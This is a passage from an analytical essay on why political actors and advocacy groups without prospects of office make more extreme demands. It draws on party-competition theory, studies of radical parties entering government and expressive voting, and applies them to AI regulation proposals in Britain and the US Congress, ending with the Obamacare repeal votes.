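He also described parties that take an extreme position to influence a larger party. His example was the States' Rights Party of 1948, through which southern segregationists threatened the Democrats over civil rights. On the same line of voters, a government at 45 and a main opposition at 55 would each win half the vote. A small party entering at 80 would take everyone above 67.5, or 32.5 per cent of the vote, and leave the main opposition with 17.5 per cent. If the small party agreed to withdraw in return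 for the main opposition moving to 75, the main opposition would win 40 per cent. It would still lose, but much less badly, so the small party can expect it to listen.

Sartori used this idea. As Evans explains, he counted a party as relevant if a workable coalition might need it, or if it could threaten other parties with losses unless they moved in its direction. He called this second power "blackmail potential." A party can have it with no prospect of governing, so an actor that makes extreme demands may still have influence, and may get it by making those demands.

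Downs's parties care only about office. The Norwegian political scientist Kaare Strøm, in *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties* (1990), distinguished parties that seek votes, office or policy, and argued that real parties trade off these aims. A party that mainly wants ministries will give up policies to join a coalition, but one that mainly wants policies may refuse a ministry if accepting it means voting against them. According to the encyclopedia article *Political Party Systems*, people who define parties by what they ought to do tend to describe them as policy-seeking, because they think a party's job is to turn citizens' preferences into policy.

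Strøm also asked how much influence a party gains by entering government. In some parliaments, including Norway's, strong committees let the opposition shape laws, while governing parties often lose votes at the next election. A party there may sensibly stay out of government. Such a party has chosen to be out of office, and it still has considerable influence and detailed knowledge of legislation. It is therefore an awkward case for the view that parties take extreme positions because they are excluded from office.

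Advocacy groups come closest to Strøm's policy-seeking type, since they don't win seats or run ministries. But they have to keep donors and members, which may affect their demands much as seeking votes affects a party's.

### The expectation of governing

Downs and Sartori describe different kinds of opposition, so their predictions are compatible. Downs expected moderation from an opposition that wants to govern and has a fair chance of doing so after the next election. Sartori expected extreme demands from an opposition with little or no chance of governing, and he too expected moderation where parties alternate in power. Tocqueville's writers had never governed and had no prospect of doing so. The prediction of extreme demands therefore applies to actors that do not expect to govern, not to every party that has lost an election.

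Britain and Italy in the decades after the Second World War illustrate the contrast. In Britain, Labour and the Conservatives took turns in office. The opposition appointed a shadow cabinet, with a spokesman to follow each important minister, and could expect to inherit the budget it was criticising. *Responsible Parties* (Rosenbluth and Shapiro, 2018) opens with a passage by Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the opposition in such systems has "the certainty that it is the ruler of tomorrow".

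In Italy the Christian Democrats held the centre and sat in every government. The Communists were the second-largest party but had no ministers after 1947, and the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement (MSI) had even less hope of any. Neither party had much reason to work out what its promises would cost. The centre slowly lost support, as Sartori's theory would suggest. According to Evans, the Christian Democrats' share of the vote fell from 48.5 per cent in 1948 to 32.9 per cent in 1983.

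Arendt thought that governments in multiparty systems did not feel fully responsible either. Coalition partners can blame one another when a policy fails. If accountability makes parties moderate, a party in a large coalition should be less moderate than one that governs alone. Sartori's theory does not imply this, because he expected the extreme promises to come from parties outside the coalition.

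Sartori tried to measure the distance between parties. Surveys, mostly from 1974 to 1976, asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 on the far left to 10 on the far right. For each country, he took the average positions of the leftmost and rightmost parties' supporters and divided the gap between them by 9, the length of the scale. In Italy, the Communists' supporters averaged 2.5 and the MSI's averaged 8.3, which gives an index of 5.8/9, or 0.64.

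| Country | Index of polarisation, mid-1970s |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.08 |
| Switzerland | 0.27 |
| Britain | 0.31 |
| Netherlands | 0.33 |
| France | 0.57 |
| Italy | 0.64 |
| Finland | 0.64 |

The American and Italian figures are what Sartori would expect, but the number of parties can't be the whole explanation. Switzerland and the Netherlands, in the middle of the table, each had several important parties but scored about the same as Britain. Four parties shared the Swiss government, so most of the large parties expected to help run the country, which fits the idea that expectations matter.

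The figures are weaker evidence about demands, because they record where voters placed themselves, not what party leaders promised. Sartori acknowledged that research by Robert Putnam and colleagues had found that Italian politicians drew closer together between 1968 and 1981, while voters hardly moved.

Paul Pennings, whose work Evans criticises, used a different measure and found that the systems Sartori called polarised had the lowest polarisation of any type from the 1950s to the 1980s. The formula squares each party's distance from the average position and weights it by the party's share of the vote, so small parties count for little.

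In one hypothetical country, a centre party at 5 has 90 per cent of the vote and two tiny parties stand at 1 and 9. In another, two equal parties stand at 3.5 and 6.5. Sartori's index is 0.89 for the first country and 0.33 for the second, while the weighted formula gives 1.6 and 2.25, so the two measures rank the countries in opposite order. Sartori's index measures the distance between the most extreme actors, and the weighted formula measures how divided the electorate is. Sartori's is more useful for studying whether actors with no hope of office ask for more, since such actors are often small.

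The United States no longer fits Sartori's or Downs's account well. Its two parties still alternate in power, but they are much further apart than they were in the 1970s. This may be partly because voters have gathered at the two ends, an exception Downs allowed for, and partly because candidates in primary elections must first please their own side. Since a party can expect to govern and still take positions far from its rival's, the expectation of governing is at best one influence on what a party asks for.

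The explanations are easier to tell apart in cases where experience and prospects do not go together. Consider a former minister who will never return to office, and a new party that has never governed but will probably win the next election:

| Explanation | Former minister | New party |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperience (Tocqueville) | Moderate | Extreme |
| Personal ethic (Weber) | Depends on the person | Depends on its leaders |
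| No expectation of having to deliver (Sartori) | Extreme | Moderate |
| No commitments to honour (Mair) | Extreme | Extreme until it takes office |
| Competition for votes (Downs) | No prediction | Moderate, if it has one main rival |

Advocacy groups are a harder test than either, because none of them expects to govern. Sartori's premise applies equally to Encode and PauseAI, yet Encode asks for audits and PauseAI asks for a pause. His argument might explain why advocacy groups in general ask for more than governing parties do, but it can't explain why the groups differ in what they ask for.

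For a group, the probability *p* in the earlier formula is the product of *q*, the chance that its demand becomes law, and *k*, the share of the blame that would fall on it if the law failed. The best demand is then 1/(2*qk*). A protest group has a low *q*. Encode has a much higher *q*, as its record in three states shows, but its *k* is close to zero because it never faces the voters. The product is small for both, so both should make very large demands.

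The formula leaves out the possibility that a group wants the policy itself, as Strøm's policy-seeking parties do. Suppose officials listen to a group, but its chance of success falls steadily from 100% for a demand of 0 to 0% for a demand of 10. If winning a demand of *x* is worth *x* to the group, its expected gain is *x*(1 − *x*/10), which is largest at *x* = 5. The group should therefore ask for half of what would make its case hopeless, even though nobody will blame it for the result. If officials would ignore the group regardless of its demands, it has no such reason to hold back and might as well ask for everything it wants.

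## What parties do when they enter government

If expecting to govern makes a party ask for less, the change should be easiest to see in a radical party that enters government for the first time. According to the inclusion-moderation thesis, such parties moderate once they take part in ordinary politics or government. In *Do European left-wing populists in government become more moderate?*, Thomeczek gives two reasons to expect this. A party that competes seriously for votes has to seek them near the centre, as Downs argued, and a party in a coalition has to compromise with its partners. Neither reason involves blame for bad results, so the thesis could be true even if such accountability had no effect.

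Most of the research concerns populist parties, which claim to speak for a virtuous people against a self-serving elite. The results conflict, partly because some researchers compared parties' promises and others compared their rhetoric, which a party can soften without changing its demands.

### Policy and tone

In some Western European countries, the mainstream parties refuse to work with the radical right (a cordon sanitaire). In others, radical right parties have had a realistic chance of office since about 2000. *Pariahs or partners?* (Akkerman and Rooduijn, 2015) compared the two groups' policies on immigration and integration over time. The ostracised parties changed little. The accepted parties became just as radical as the ostracised ones after the turn of the century, although they had been expected to soften.

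These are the issues that radical right parties are known for, which may explain why they gave up so little. Akkerman notes in *Walking Away from the Wild Side?* that such parties tend to lose votes when they moderate, although some also want office and may accept the loss. A party can more easily compromise on matters its voters don't much care about, but a party or group with a single issue has no such matters to trade away.

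Tone seems easier to change. *Revisiting the Inclusion-Moderation Thesis on Radical Right Populism* (Bernhard, 2020) examines the Geneva Citizens' Movement, a regional Swiss party that campaigns against people who commute into the canton from France. The party was in opposition until 2013, when Mauro Poggia, one of its pragmatists, won one of the seven seats in the cantonal government. Eric Stauffer and his circle still controlled the party. Stauffer had once thrown a glass of water at a rival in the cantonal parliament. In 2016 an ally of Poggia's beat him for the party presidency by one vote, and Stauffer left the party.

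Bernhard scored 167 articles that the party's newspaper published between 2008 and 2018. An article got one point for each of four populist elements: treating the people as a single body, condemning the elite, describing the two as enemies, and demanding more power for the people. The average score fell from 1.00 in opposition to 0.67 in government under Stauffer's circle, and then to 0.27 under Poggia's allies. When Bernhard controlled for subject, campaigns and authorship, the first fall was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed the usual threshold.

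If one member had voted differently, the party would have been in the same government with Stauffer in charge, and its newspaper would probably have kept a louder tone. The party evidently had a good deal of freedom over its tone while in office.

The party programme stayed the same after Stauffer left. In office, the party got more of what it wanted when Poggia extended a rule favouring local jobseekers to 250 organisations that receive public subsidies. Before the split, the two men had divided the work, and a local journalist wrote that "when Stauffer lights the fire, Poggia waters it down". Bernhard's study covers only one small party. The newspaper appeared mainly before elections and referendums, so it may exaggerate how the party usually sounded.

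A much larger study, *Why Government Parties Change more than Opposition Parties* (Schumacher, van de Wardt and colleagues, 2015), seems at first to support the thesis. It covers 1,686 election programmes from 214 parties in 21 democracies between 1950 and 2013. The researchers sorted the contents into 19 categories, such as law and order, and counted how many changed from one programme to the next. Governing parties changed 4.6 categories on average and opposition parties 3.8. The gap grew when the researchers allowed for election results, shifts in public opinion and the state of the economy.

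Parties in government for the first time were the most likely to change. The researchers' examples all look like moderation. Germany's Greens, a pacifist party, approved German participation in NATO's intervention in Kosovo, and the Danish Socialist People's Party moved towards the centre on economics. But the count measures the amount of change, not its direction, so a party that became more radical would score just as highly. Parties that had almost always governed also changed drastically when they first lost office. The Dutch Christian Democrats changed 16 categories in 1998, one of the largest changes in the data.

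Schumacher and colleagues attribute all this to fear of loss. Governing parties lose votes on average, so they expect to do badly at the next election and take risks to avoid losing. An opposition party that expects to gain has no reason to take risks. This explanation is closer to accountability than anything else in these studies, but it differs because the average governing party loses votes whether or not its policies have failed.

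### Moderation as the price of admission

If mainstream parties invite only the milder radical parties into government, a researcher who compares radical parties in and out of office will find the governing ones more moderate, even if no party has changed. A party may also moderate in order to be invited, so that its moderation leads to office rather than resulting from it.

Die Linke, a German left-wing party, has never been in the national government but has governed in several states, so its branches in power can be compared with those in opposition. *Moderate in Power, Populist in Opposition?* describes a search for populist phrases in four years of Facebook posts by the party's 16 state branches. Branches in opposition used populist language more often than branches in power, according to The Loop's *The deep divisions in left-wing populism in Germany*.

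But Die Linke's branches differed from the start. In the East, the party grew out of an established one, and in Thuringia it supplied the state premier. In most western states it had no seats, and some of the offices that watch for threats to the constitution kept it under observation. A branch respectable enough to govern probably sounded milder before it took office. Thomeczek acknowledges that moderation may be a precondition of joining a government as well as an effect of it.

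The order of events is clearer in Spain. Before the left-wing party Podemos joined a coalition government in 2020, it had already accepted the constraints of the Spanish constitution, and one widely used classification no longer lists it as populist from 2019 onward. The Socialists, its future partners, moved left over the same period, so both parties made concessions for the coalition. Evidence also suggests that Podemos toned down its language further once in government.

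The Greek party Syriza compromised only after it took power. It won the election of January 2015, and in July Greek voters rejected the terms of an international bailout in a referendum called by the government. Greece still needed loans, and within days the government agreed to another bailout. Syriza's most radical members of parliament refused to vote for the austerity measures and founded their own party, which failed to win a seat. The parliamentary party therefore became more moderate partly because its radicals had left. A shortage of money forced the government to change course, which fits Mair's account of inherited constraints better than an explanation based on fear of blame.

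Thomeczek argues in *Inclusion-moderation or moderation-inclusion?* that researchers should look at the period just before a party enters government. He expected the Swiss People's Party and the Austrian Freedom Party to become more moderate when they saw a chance of office. He expected Alternative for Germany, which no other national party would work with, to become more radical to stand out, much as Sartori would have predicted.

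The Swiss party is a good test because it had always been in government until it spent 2008 in opposition. Its press releases became much less populist that autumn, when a minister looked likely to resign and free a seat. Once the party had the seat, its releases became more populist again. The Austrian party's releases followed a similar pattern before it joined the government in 2017, but too weakly to rule out chance. The Swiss party therefore seems to have moderated more to get into government than because of what it learned there.

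Law and Justice in Poland and Fidesz in Hungary governed for years with absolute majorities and, according to Thomeczek, became more radical. If accountability made parties moderate, these two should have moderated more than any coalition partner, because they had nobody to share the blame with. Having no partners to satisfy seems to have mattered more. Two cases can't settle the question, and a government that weakens courts and the press also makes itself harder to blame.

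### What voters reward

The thesis assumes that a party gains something by moderating. *Government versus Opposition at the Polls* (Bawn and Somer‐Topcu, 2012) found almost the reverse for parties in government. In national elections in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1971 to 2005, governing parties did better when they took relatively extreme positions, while opposition parties did better with moderate ones.

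Their explanation is that voters are used to seeing governing parties compromise, so they discount what those parties say. Suppose voters assume that a government will deliver half of what it announces. To make them expect a policy of 4, a governing party must announce 8. Voters discount an opposition party's announcements less, and if they took it fully at its word, it would need to announce only 4. This argument applies best to parties that might govern, whereas Sartori's was about parties that never will.

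By contrast, *After Defeat*, by Margalit, Slough and Ting, found that parties that had just lost power were 13.7 percentage points less likely to run as centrists at the next election, a drop of about a third from the baseline of 38.9 per cent. The finding comes from a sample of 1,888 observations, based on election programmes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 1945 and 2015. The study counted a programme as centrist if it lay within half a standard deviation of its country's average on a left-right scale.

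Governing parties that were about to lose office had similar programmes to those about to keep it. The two groups differed only after the defeat, so it is unlikely that the losers were simply more extreme all along. But when the researchers measured the direction of each shift, defeat alone did not predict a move towards the extremes. Parties tended to reverse the shift they had made before the last election, and those that had lost power did so about 50 per cent more strongly. The researchers do not claim that losing office caused any of this, and their theory is about which faction chooses the candidate.

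They also found that parties which moved away from the centre after a defeat were somewhat more likely to return to power. This is hard to reconcile with Bawn and Somer‐Topcu's finding that opposition parties do better with moderate positions. The two studies covered different countries and measured success differently, which matters because a party can lose votes and still enter government if its allies do well. Confidently claiming that voters either punish or reward extreme opposition parties means relying on one of these results and ignoring the other.

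### Labour's promise of binding rules

One of Margalit and colleagues' examples is Britain's Labour Party, which moved left under Ed Miliband after it lost power in 2010. By 2024 it had moved back and expected to win. In its manifesto, it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The promise on AI models was narrow, as one would expect from a party that thought it would soon have to keep it.

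Labour won in July 2024 with a majority of more than 170 seats, so it could have passed almost any law it wanted. Its record since then is easy to trace:

- In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. They did not announce a bill.
- In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still promised a law within a year.
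- In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for attracting data centres and spreading the use of AI.
- In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration.
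- In June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.
- By September 2026 the government still had no bill on frontier models.

Labour never withdrew the promise, so its public demand may not have changed. In practice, it kept the existing policy, which relied on voluntary cooperation between the AI Security Institute and developers.

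American pressure fits the timing of the delay in 2025. Donald Trump had just returned to office hostile to foreign regulation of American technology companies, and Britain wanted to avoid his tariffs. That pressure can't explain the vague wording of July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, but growth policy can. Labour had made economic growth its central promise, and ministers hoped that AI companies would invest in Britain. The two explanations are hard to separate for the 2025 delay, since most of the companies with money to invest were American.

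The copyright dispute is a more ordinary explanation for the delay. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill because peers wanted protection for artists whose work AI companies use in training. Ministers could expect the same fight over any AI bill. This explains some of the delay, but the government had the votes to pass an AI bill if it had badly wanted one.

Ministers may also have concluded from their time in office that binding rules would put companies' voluntary cooperation at risk. Through the institute, officials could already test models before release, although they had no legal power to demand access. This would be the kind of moderation through experience that Tocqueville described. The explanation is plausible, but the first retreat came within two weeks of the election, which left very little time to learn from experience.

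The manifesto sentence's other promise, to ban intimate deepfakes, helps to choose between these explanations. Parliament made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. A general tendency for governments to moderate can't explain why the same party, with the same experience of government, kept one promise and not the other. Concern about growth and American pressure can, because the deepfake ban threatened no investment or trade deal. The ban was also popular and easier to draft, which doubtless helped.

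Accountability for results may partly explain why governing parties put growth ahead of AI regulation. Voters can see weak growth every few months and will blame the government for it. A disaster caused by an unregulated AI model might never happen, or might happen under another government. A minister who worries about blame would therefore put growth first, even if the disaster would be far worse. Members of Parliament who were not ministers had less to fear from asking for binding rules, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for them.

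### Two bills in one Congress

American legislators made a wider range of demands than British ministers did. In 2026 members of the same Congress proposed both an audit law and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The audit law is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The table compares the two bills, using Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

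| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of developers | Publish information about models, plan for severe risks, report incidents, submit to independent review | Obtain a federal charter and open systems, staff and facilities to regulators |
| Release of a model | Allowed, but the government can step in if a model poses catastrophic risk | Only with federal approval |
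| Development | No general limit | Pause on the most powerful systems until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written rules |
| Permanent bans | None reported | Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, models that try to escape oversight or deceive people |

The FRONTIER Act is a middle option between audits and government power to block a model. Competing private organisations licensed by the government would carry out the audits, and could lose their licences if their work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this system, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

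The Sanders–Casar bill includes nearly every step on the scale of demands. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could have to hand over their technology for the government to destroy. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on the laws against building nuclear weapons. Casar described the equally drastic bill in milder terms, reassuring users that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT."

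The contrast between the sponsors seems to fit the thesis, but party ideology could explain it just as well. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time. Obernolte, in the majority, asked for audits, while Sanders and Casar, in the minority, asked for a ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and understands his party's distaste for intervening in business as deeply as he understands the technology. He probably would not have proposed a ban from the minority either.

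Trahan and Casar make a better comparison. Both were House Democrats in the minority, so neither could pass a bill without Republican votes. Trahan worked with a Republican on a proposal that might pass. Casar worked with a senator from his own side on a proposal that Scripps News judged unlikely to pass. Being out of power therefore did not determine what a Democrat asked for. The choice of partner may have determined it, or each may have picked a partner who already wanted the same thing, which is the problem of reverse causation again.

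The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had to bargain for votes, which sponsors of a bill that nobody expects to pass can mostly avoid. The act began in June as part of a 269-page draft. The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. It also offered opponents of state regulation a three-year preemption of state laws on how developers build AI models. When the draft appeared, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte later called the process "frustratingly slow".

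Sanders has been in Congress since 1991 and has chaired three Senate committees, so inexperience can't explain the Sanders–Casar bill. He may never run again, since his current term lasts until January 2031, when he will be 89. That would leave him free to ask for what he thinks is right, but he has held positions well to the left of his colleagues for his entire career, including when he had elections ahead of him.

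Other Democrats responded to the same events with various proposals that fell short of the ban. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Common Dreams reported that Sanders wanted a pause and a ban, while Representative Ro Khanna wanted to stop recursive self-improvement and make companies liable for harm caused by their AI. Ted Lieu, another Democrat, had already proposed the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican. Sanders, Khanna and Lieu were all in the minority in Congress.

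### What to expect in 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so its sponsors must introduce it again. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December.

Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, but Democrats will not govern in the usual sense. Trump remains president until January 2029 and told the United Nations in September that he was "not going to stifle growth" of AI. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to reach him, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. This complicates a simple reading of the thesis, on which control of the agenda should lead Democrats to ask for less. They would take up something like the FRONTIER Act, and Sanders and Casar would soften their ban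 or see it ignored.

A Democratic House majority can use its votes to make law or to show voters where the party stands. To make law, Democrats need Republican support and probably the president's signature, which should keep their demands close to an audit bill. To show voters where they stand, they can pass a much stronger bill, knowing that it will fail in the Senate or be vetoed. Nobody will hold them responsible for the results of a law that never takes effect, so Sartori's argument about promises that parties won't have to keep applies to a majority too. Both kinds of bill may well appear in 2027. The bills that Democrats negotiate with the White House will be better evidence of whether the party has moderated than the ones they pass for show.

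Research on parties gives little reason to expect a dramatic change. In Schumacher and colleagues' data, newcomers to government changed most, but the Democrats held both chambers as recently as 2022. Margalit and colleagues count the president's party as the American government, so by their measure the Democrats are still a party that lost power in 2024. Such parties are less likely than others to run from the centre.

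There is already some evidence on whether parties moderate when they have a good chance of winning office. If they do, Democrats should have been moderating in the autumn, since the president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections. Sanders and Casar presented their ban about six weeks before the election, but they don't lead the party, and its leaders never adopted the bill.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which she announced in the month of the election, is harder to interpret. It would let stronger state laws stand, so developers would face more rules than under the July version. It is also a moderate change in the sense that it is closer to existing policy. She probably made the change because her bargaining power had grown. Preemption was a concession to people who wanted fewer state rules, and a member of the incoming majority has less need to offer it. If so,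 winning power let her ask for more of what she wanted, which happened to be closer to existing policy.

A second version of the Sanders–Casar bill would be the most informative event. If the sponsors drop the permanent ban but keep the pause and federal approval, they will have moderated after their side gained power, and the reasons they give may show whether they did it for votes. If they reintroduce the same text, the simplest explanation will be that they want everything it proposes.

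## Influence and accountability as separate causes

A politician who enters government gains influence and accountability for results at the same time, so the history of parties in office can't show which of the two makes demands more modest. The distinction matters for advocacy groups because they often have one without the other. To explain voting, economists developed a theory of what happens when only influence changes, which doesn't involve blame.

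### Statements that decide nothing

In *The Charity of the Uncharitable* (1971), the economist Gordon Tullock compared giving money away with voting for a tax that gives it away. Donating $1,000 makes a person $1,000 poorer. Someone who instead votes for a $1,000 tax on himself will have to pay if it passes, but his vote almost never decides the outcome, so he can feel generous at almost no cost. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2013) puts the chance of deciding an American presidential election at about 1 in 12,500 at most. At those odds, voting for the tax costs him 8 cents on average.

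If Tullock was right, governments should spend more on welfare where a single voter is less likely to be decisive. *Expressive Voting and Government Redistribution* (Sobel and Wagner, 2004) found support for this. But places where one vote counts for little tend to be large, and large places differ from small ones in many other ways that could affect welfare spending.

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky turned the idea into a general theory of elections in 1993. A shopper gets the car she picks, but a voter gets whichever party the other voters choose. Brennan and Lomasky argue in *Democracy and Decision* that a fully rational voter may vote for an outcome she doesn't prefer, because her tiny chance of bringing an outcome about discounts its value but not the expressive benefit of taking a side.

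The theory allows for malice as well as altruism among people with little influence. In a passage that the libertarian blogger DBx quotes in *Quotation of the Day* (2019), Brennan and Lomasky expect nearly free voting to encourage "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious", and they suspect that the secret ballot favours malice. Advocacy groups make their demands in public, so the worry about secrecy applies less to them.

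DBx also imagines voting for a candidate who promises to end all government funding of higher education, even though this would cut DBx's own income considerably, and then boasting of his principles. His listener should not be impressed, because the vote did nothing to bring the cut closer. But the listener also can't conclude that he is a hypocrite who would keep the funding if the decision were his alone. Similarly, a powerless group that demands a ban on superintelligence may sincerely want it, but the demand alone doesn't show what the group would do if it could decide.

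In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) predicted that an option voters consider morally better is more likely to win in a large election than in a small one, even if the voters have the same preferences in both. They tested this in an experiment. Suppose a voter would gain $5 if the selfish option won, and would get 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from voting for the fairer one. If his vote is certain to decide the election, voting for the fairer option costs him $5, so he votes selfishly. If his vote has a one in ten chance of deciding it, voting for the fairer option costs him 50 cents on average, and he could go either way. If the chance is one in a hundred, it costs him 5 cents on average, so he votes for the fairer option.

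When voting is optional, the makeup of the electorate also changes as each vote matters less. People who care only about the money stop voting, so those with strong moral feelings make up a larger share of voters.

Participants in the experiment could vote for an option that was better for themselves, vote for one that was fairer to others, or abstain. The researchers varied the chance that any one vote would decide the result, and selfish votes became less common as that chance fell. This is better evidence than a comparison of welfare budgets, because the researchers changed participants' influence without making anyone answer for the result. But voting for a fair option is different from making an extreme demand, and people may behave differently when the stakes go beyond money provided by an experimenter.

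The second effect may matter as much as the first for advocacy groups. A campaign with hardly any chance of success will lose the people who joined to get a law passed and keep those who think it is worth speaking out anyway. Its demands could then become more extreme without any member changing their mind.

### A model with both causes

A small model can show how influence and accountability might work separately. It is a made-up illustration and does not come from the literature. An actor chooses a demand *x* between 0, which is existing policy, and 1, which is the most extreme demand available. Its payoff is

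*U* = π(1 − *x*)(*x* − *rx*²) + *ex*

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the actor's influence. The chance that its demand becomes law is π(1 − *x*), so larger demands are less likely to succeed and a demand of 1 never does.
- *r* is the share of the policy's costs that falls on the actor, which represents accountability for results. The costs grow with the square of the demand, and the actor bears them only if the policy becomes law.
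- *e* is the expressive benefit per unit of demand, which the actor gets whether or not it wins.

Without accountability (*r* = 0), the best demand is *x* = ½ + *e*/(2π), capped at 1. With full accountability (*r* = 1), full influence (π = 1) and an expressive benefit of *e* = 0.2, the best demand solves 3*x*² − 4*x* + 1.2 = 0 and is about 0.46. The table gives the best demand at other levels of influence, with *e* still at 0.2.

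| Influence (π) | No accountability (*r* = 0) | Full accountability (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

An actor with little influence asks for everything, whether or not it would be held accountable, because it will almost certainly never have a result to answer for. If its influence rises from 0.1 to 1, its best demand falls to 0.6 even without accountability. Accountability lowers the demand further, to 0.46. Higher influence causes most of the reduction in this example, though other numbers could change the proportions.

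The middle rows are more surprising, because at an influence of 0.3 or 0.6 an accountable actor asks for more than an unaccountable one. A demand of 1 cannot pass, so it brings the full expressive benefit with no risk of blame. Accountability makes winning less attractive, so an accountable actor with an influence of 0.8 or less does better by making a demand that cannot pass. Politicians are in roughly this position when they vote for a bill that they know the president will veto.

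If there is no expressive benefit (*e* = 0), influence makes no difference. The best demand is 0.5 without accountability and 0.33 with it, however small the actor's chance of being heard, because π then multiplies the whole payoff and doesn't affect which demand is best. So influence makes an actor more moderate in this model only because it increases the expected loss from making a bolder demand for its expressive benefit. A group whose supporters did not reward bold demands would ask for the same policy before and after officials began listening to it.

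This argument depends heavily on several assumptions, including that supporters always prefer a bolder demand. If a group's donors admired pragmatism and were happiest with a demand of 0.3, the group would ask for about 0.3 when it had no influence and more as its influence grew.

Another assumption is that influence improves the odds of every demand in the same proportion. Influence might instead let an actor win things that were previously out of reach. If the chance of success were 1 − *x*/π, an actor with no expressive benefit and no accountability would choose *x* = π/2. It would ask for 0.25 at an influence of 0.5 and for 0.5 at an influence of 1, so the more powerful actor would ask for more. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may be an example, since she dropped a concession on preemption in the month her party won the House.

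The model also leaves out blame for doing nothing. An official who rejected a strong AI law before a disaster would have to answer for that too, and fear of that blame would lead her to demand more. Voters do not seem to apply this pressure consistently, because before a disaster they cannot see what the missing law would have prevented.

### A repeal that could not pass, and one that could

The best-known case of politicians changing their votes once those votes would have real consequences concerns the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. On 3 December 2015 the Senate voted 52–47 to repeal much of it (Congressional Record, 2015), with only two Republicans, Susan Collins and Mark Kirk, voting against (Attias, 2015). Obama was certain to veto the bill, and he did. The House then voted on overriding him, but the 241 votes in favor were 44 short of the required two-thirds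 (ProPublica, *House Vote 53*).

On 26 July 2017, with Donald Trump waiting to sign, the Senate rejected a repeal of Obamacare by 55 votes to 45. *Senate rejects measure that would repeal Obamacare without replacing it* (Werner and Fram, 2017) described the 2015 text as nearly identical to this one. Seven Republicans voted no, and *6 of the 7 Republicans Who Sunk the Latest GOP Health Care* (Mukherjee, 2017) pointed out that all of them except Collins had voted yes in 2015. Before the vote, Senator Rand Paul said repeal would pass if every Republican who had voted for it in the past did so again (Boehm, 2017). Those six votes would have passed it 51–49, as he predicted.

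The two texts differed only slightly. The 2017 version barred people from using subsidies to buy insurance that covers abortion, according to EY's *Senate rejects clean repeal bill 45-55, more votes expected* (2017). Both versions cut off federal money for a year to Planned Parenthood, a network of reproductive health clinics. The abortion clause may have bothered one or two of the six, but most of the public argument was about people losing their insurance. The Congressional Budget Office expected repeal to leave 32 million more people uninsured.

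Two days after the vote, on 28 July, the Senate also narrowly rejected a "skinny" repeal that would have removed only a few parts of the law. The six senators who had switched divided over it:

| Senator | State had expanded Medicaid by the 2015 vote | Next election for the seat | Vote on the skinny repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar Alexander, Tennessee | No | 2020 | Yes |
| Shelley Moore Capito, West Virginia | Yes | 2020 | Yes |
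| Dean Heller, Nevada | Yes | 2018 | Yes |
| John McCain, Arizona | Yes | 2022 | No |
| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Yes | 2022 | No |
| Rob Portman, Ohio | Yes | 2022 | Yes |

Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act had paid states to extend it. When they voted for repeal in 2015, five of the six represented states that had already extended Medicaid. Their constituents had about as much to lose then as in 2017, but repeal could have taken effect only in 2017.

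Four of the six supported the skinny repeal, so they moderated their demand without abandoning it. But some Republicans saw that bill mainly as a way to begin negotiations with the House, so voting for it did not necessarily mean supporting its contents.

Influence and accountability are hard to separate in this case because they rose together. In 2015 a senator's vote could not change the law, so no voter could lose insurance and blame the senator for it. In 2017 both were possible. A senator who feared blame and a senator who didn't want to take away people's insurance would have changed their votes at the same time. Portman said he voted as he did because Ohio families needed rescuing from the existing system and should not get a worse one. He may have meant it, and he may also have been thinking of the next election.

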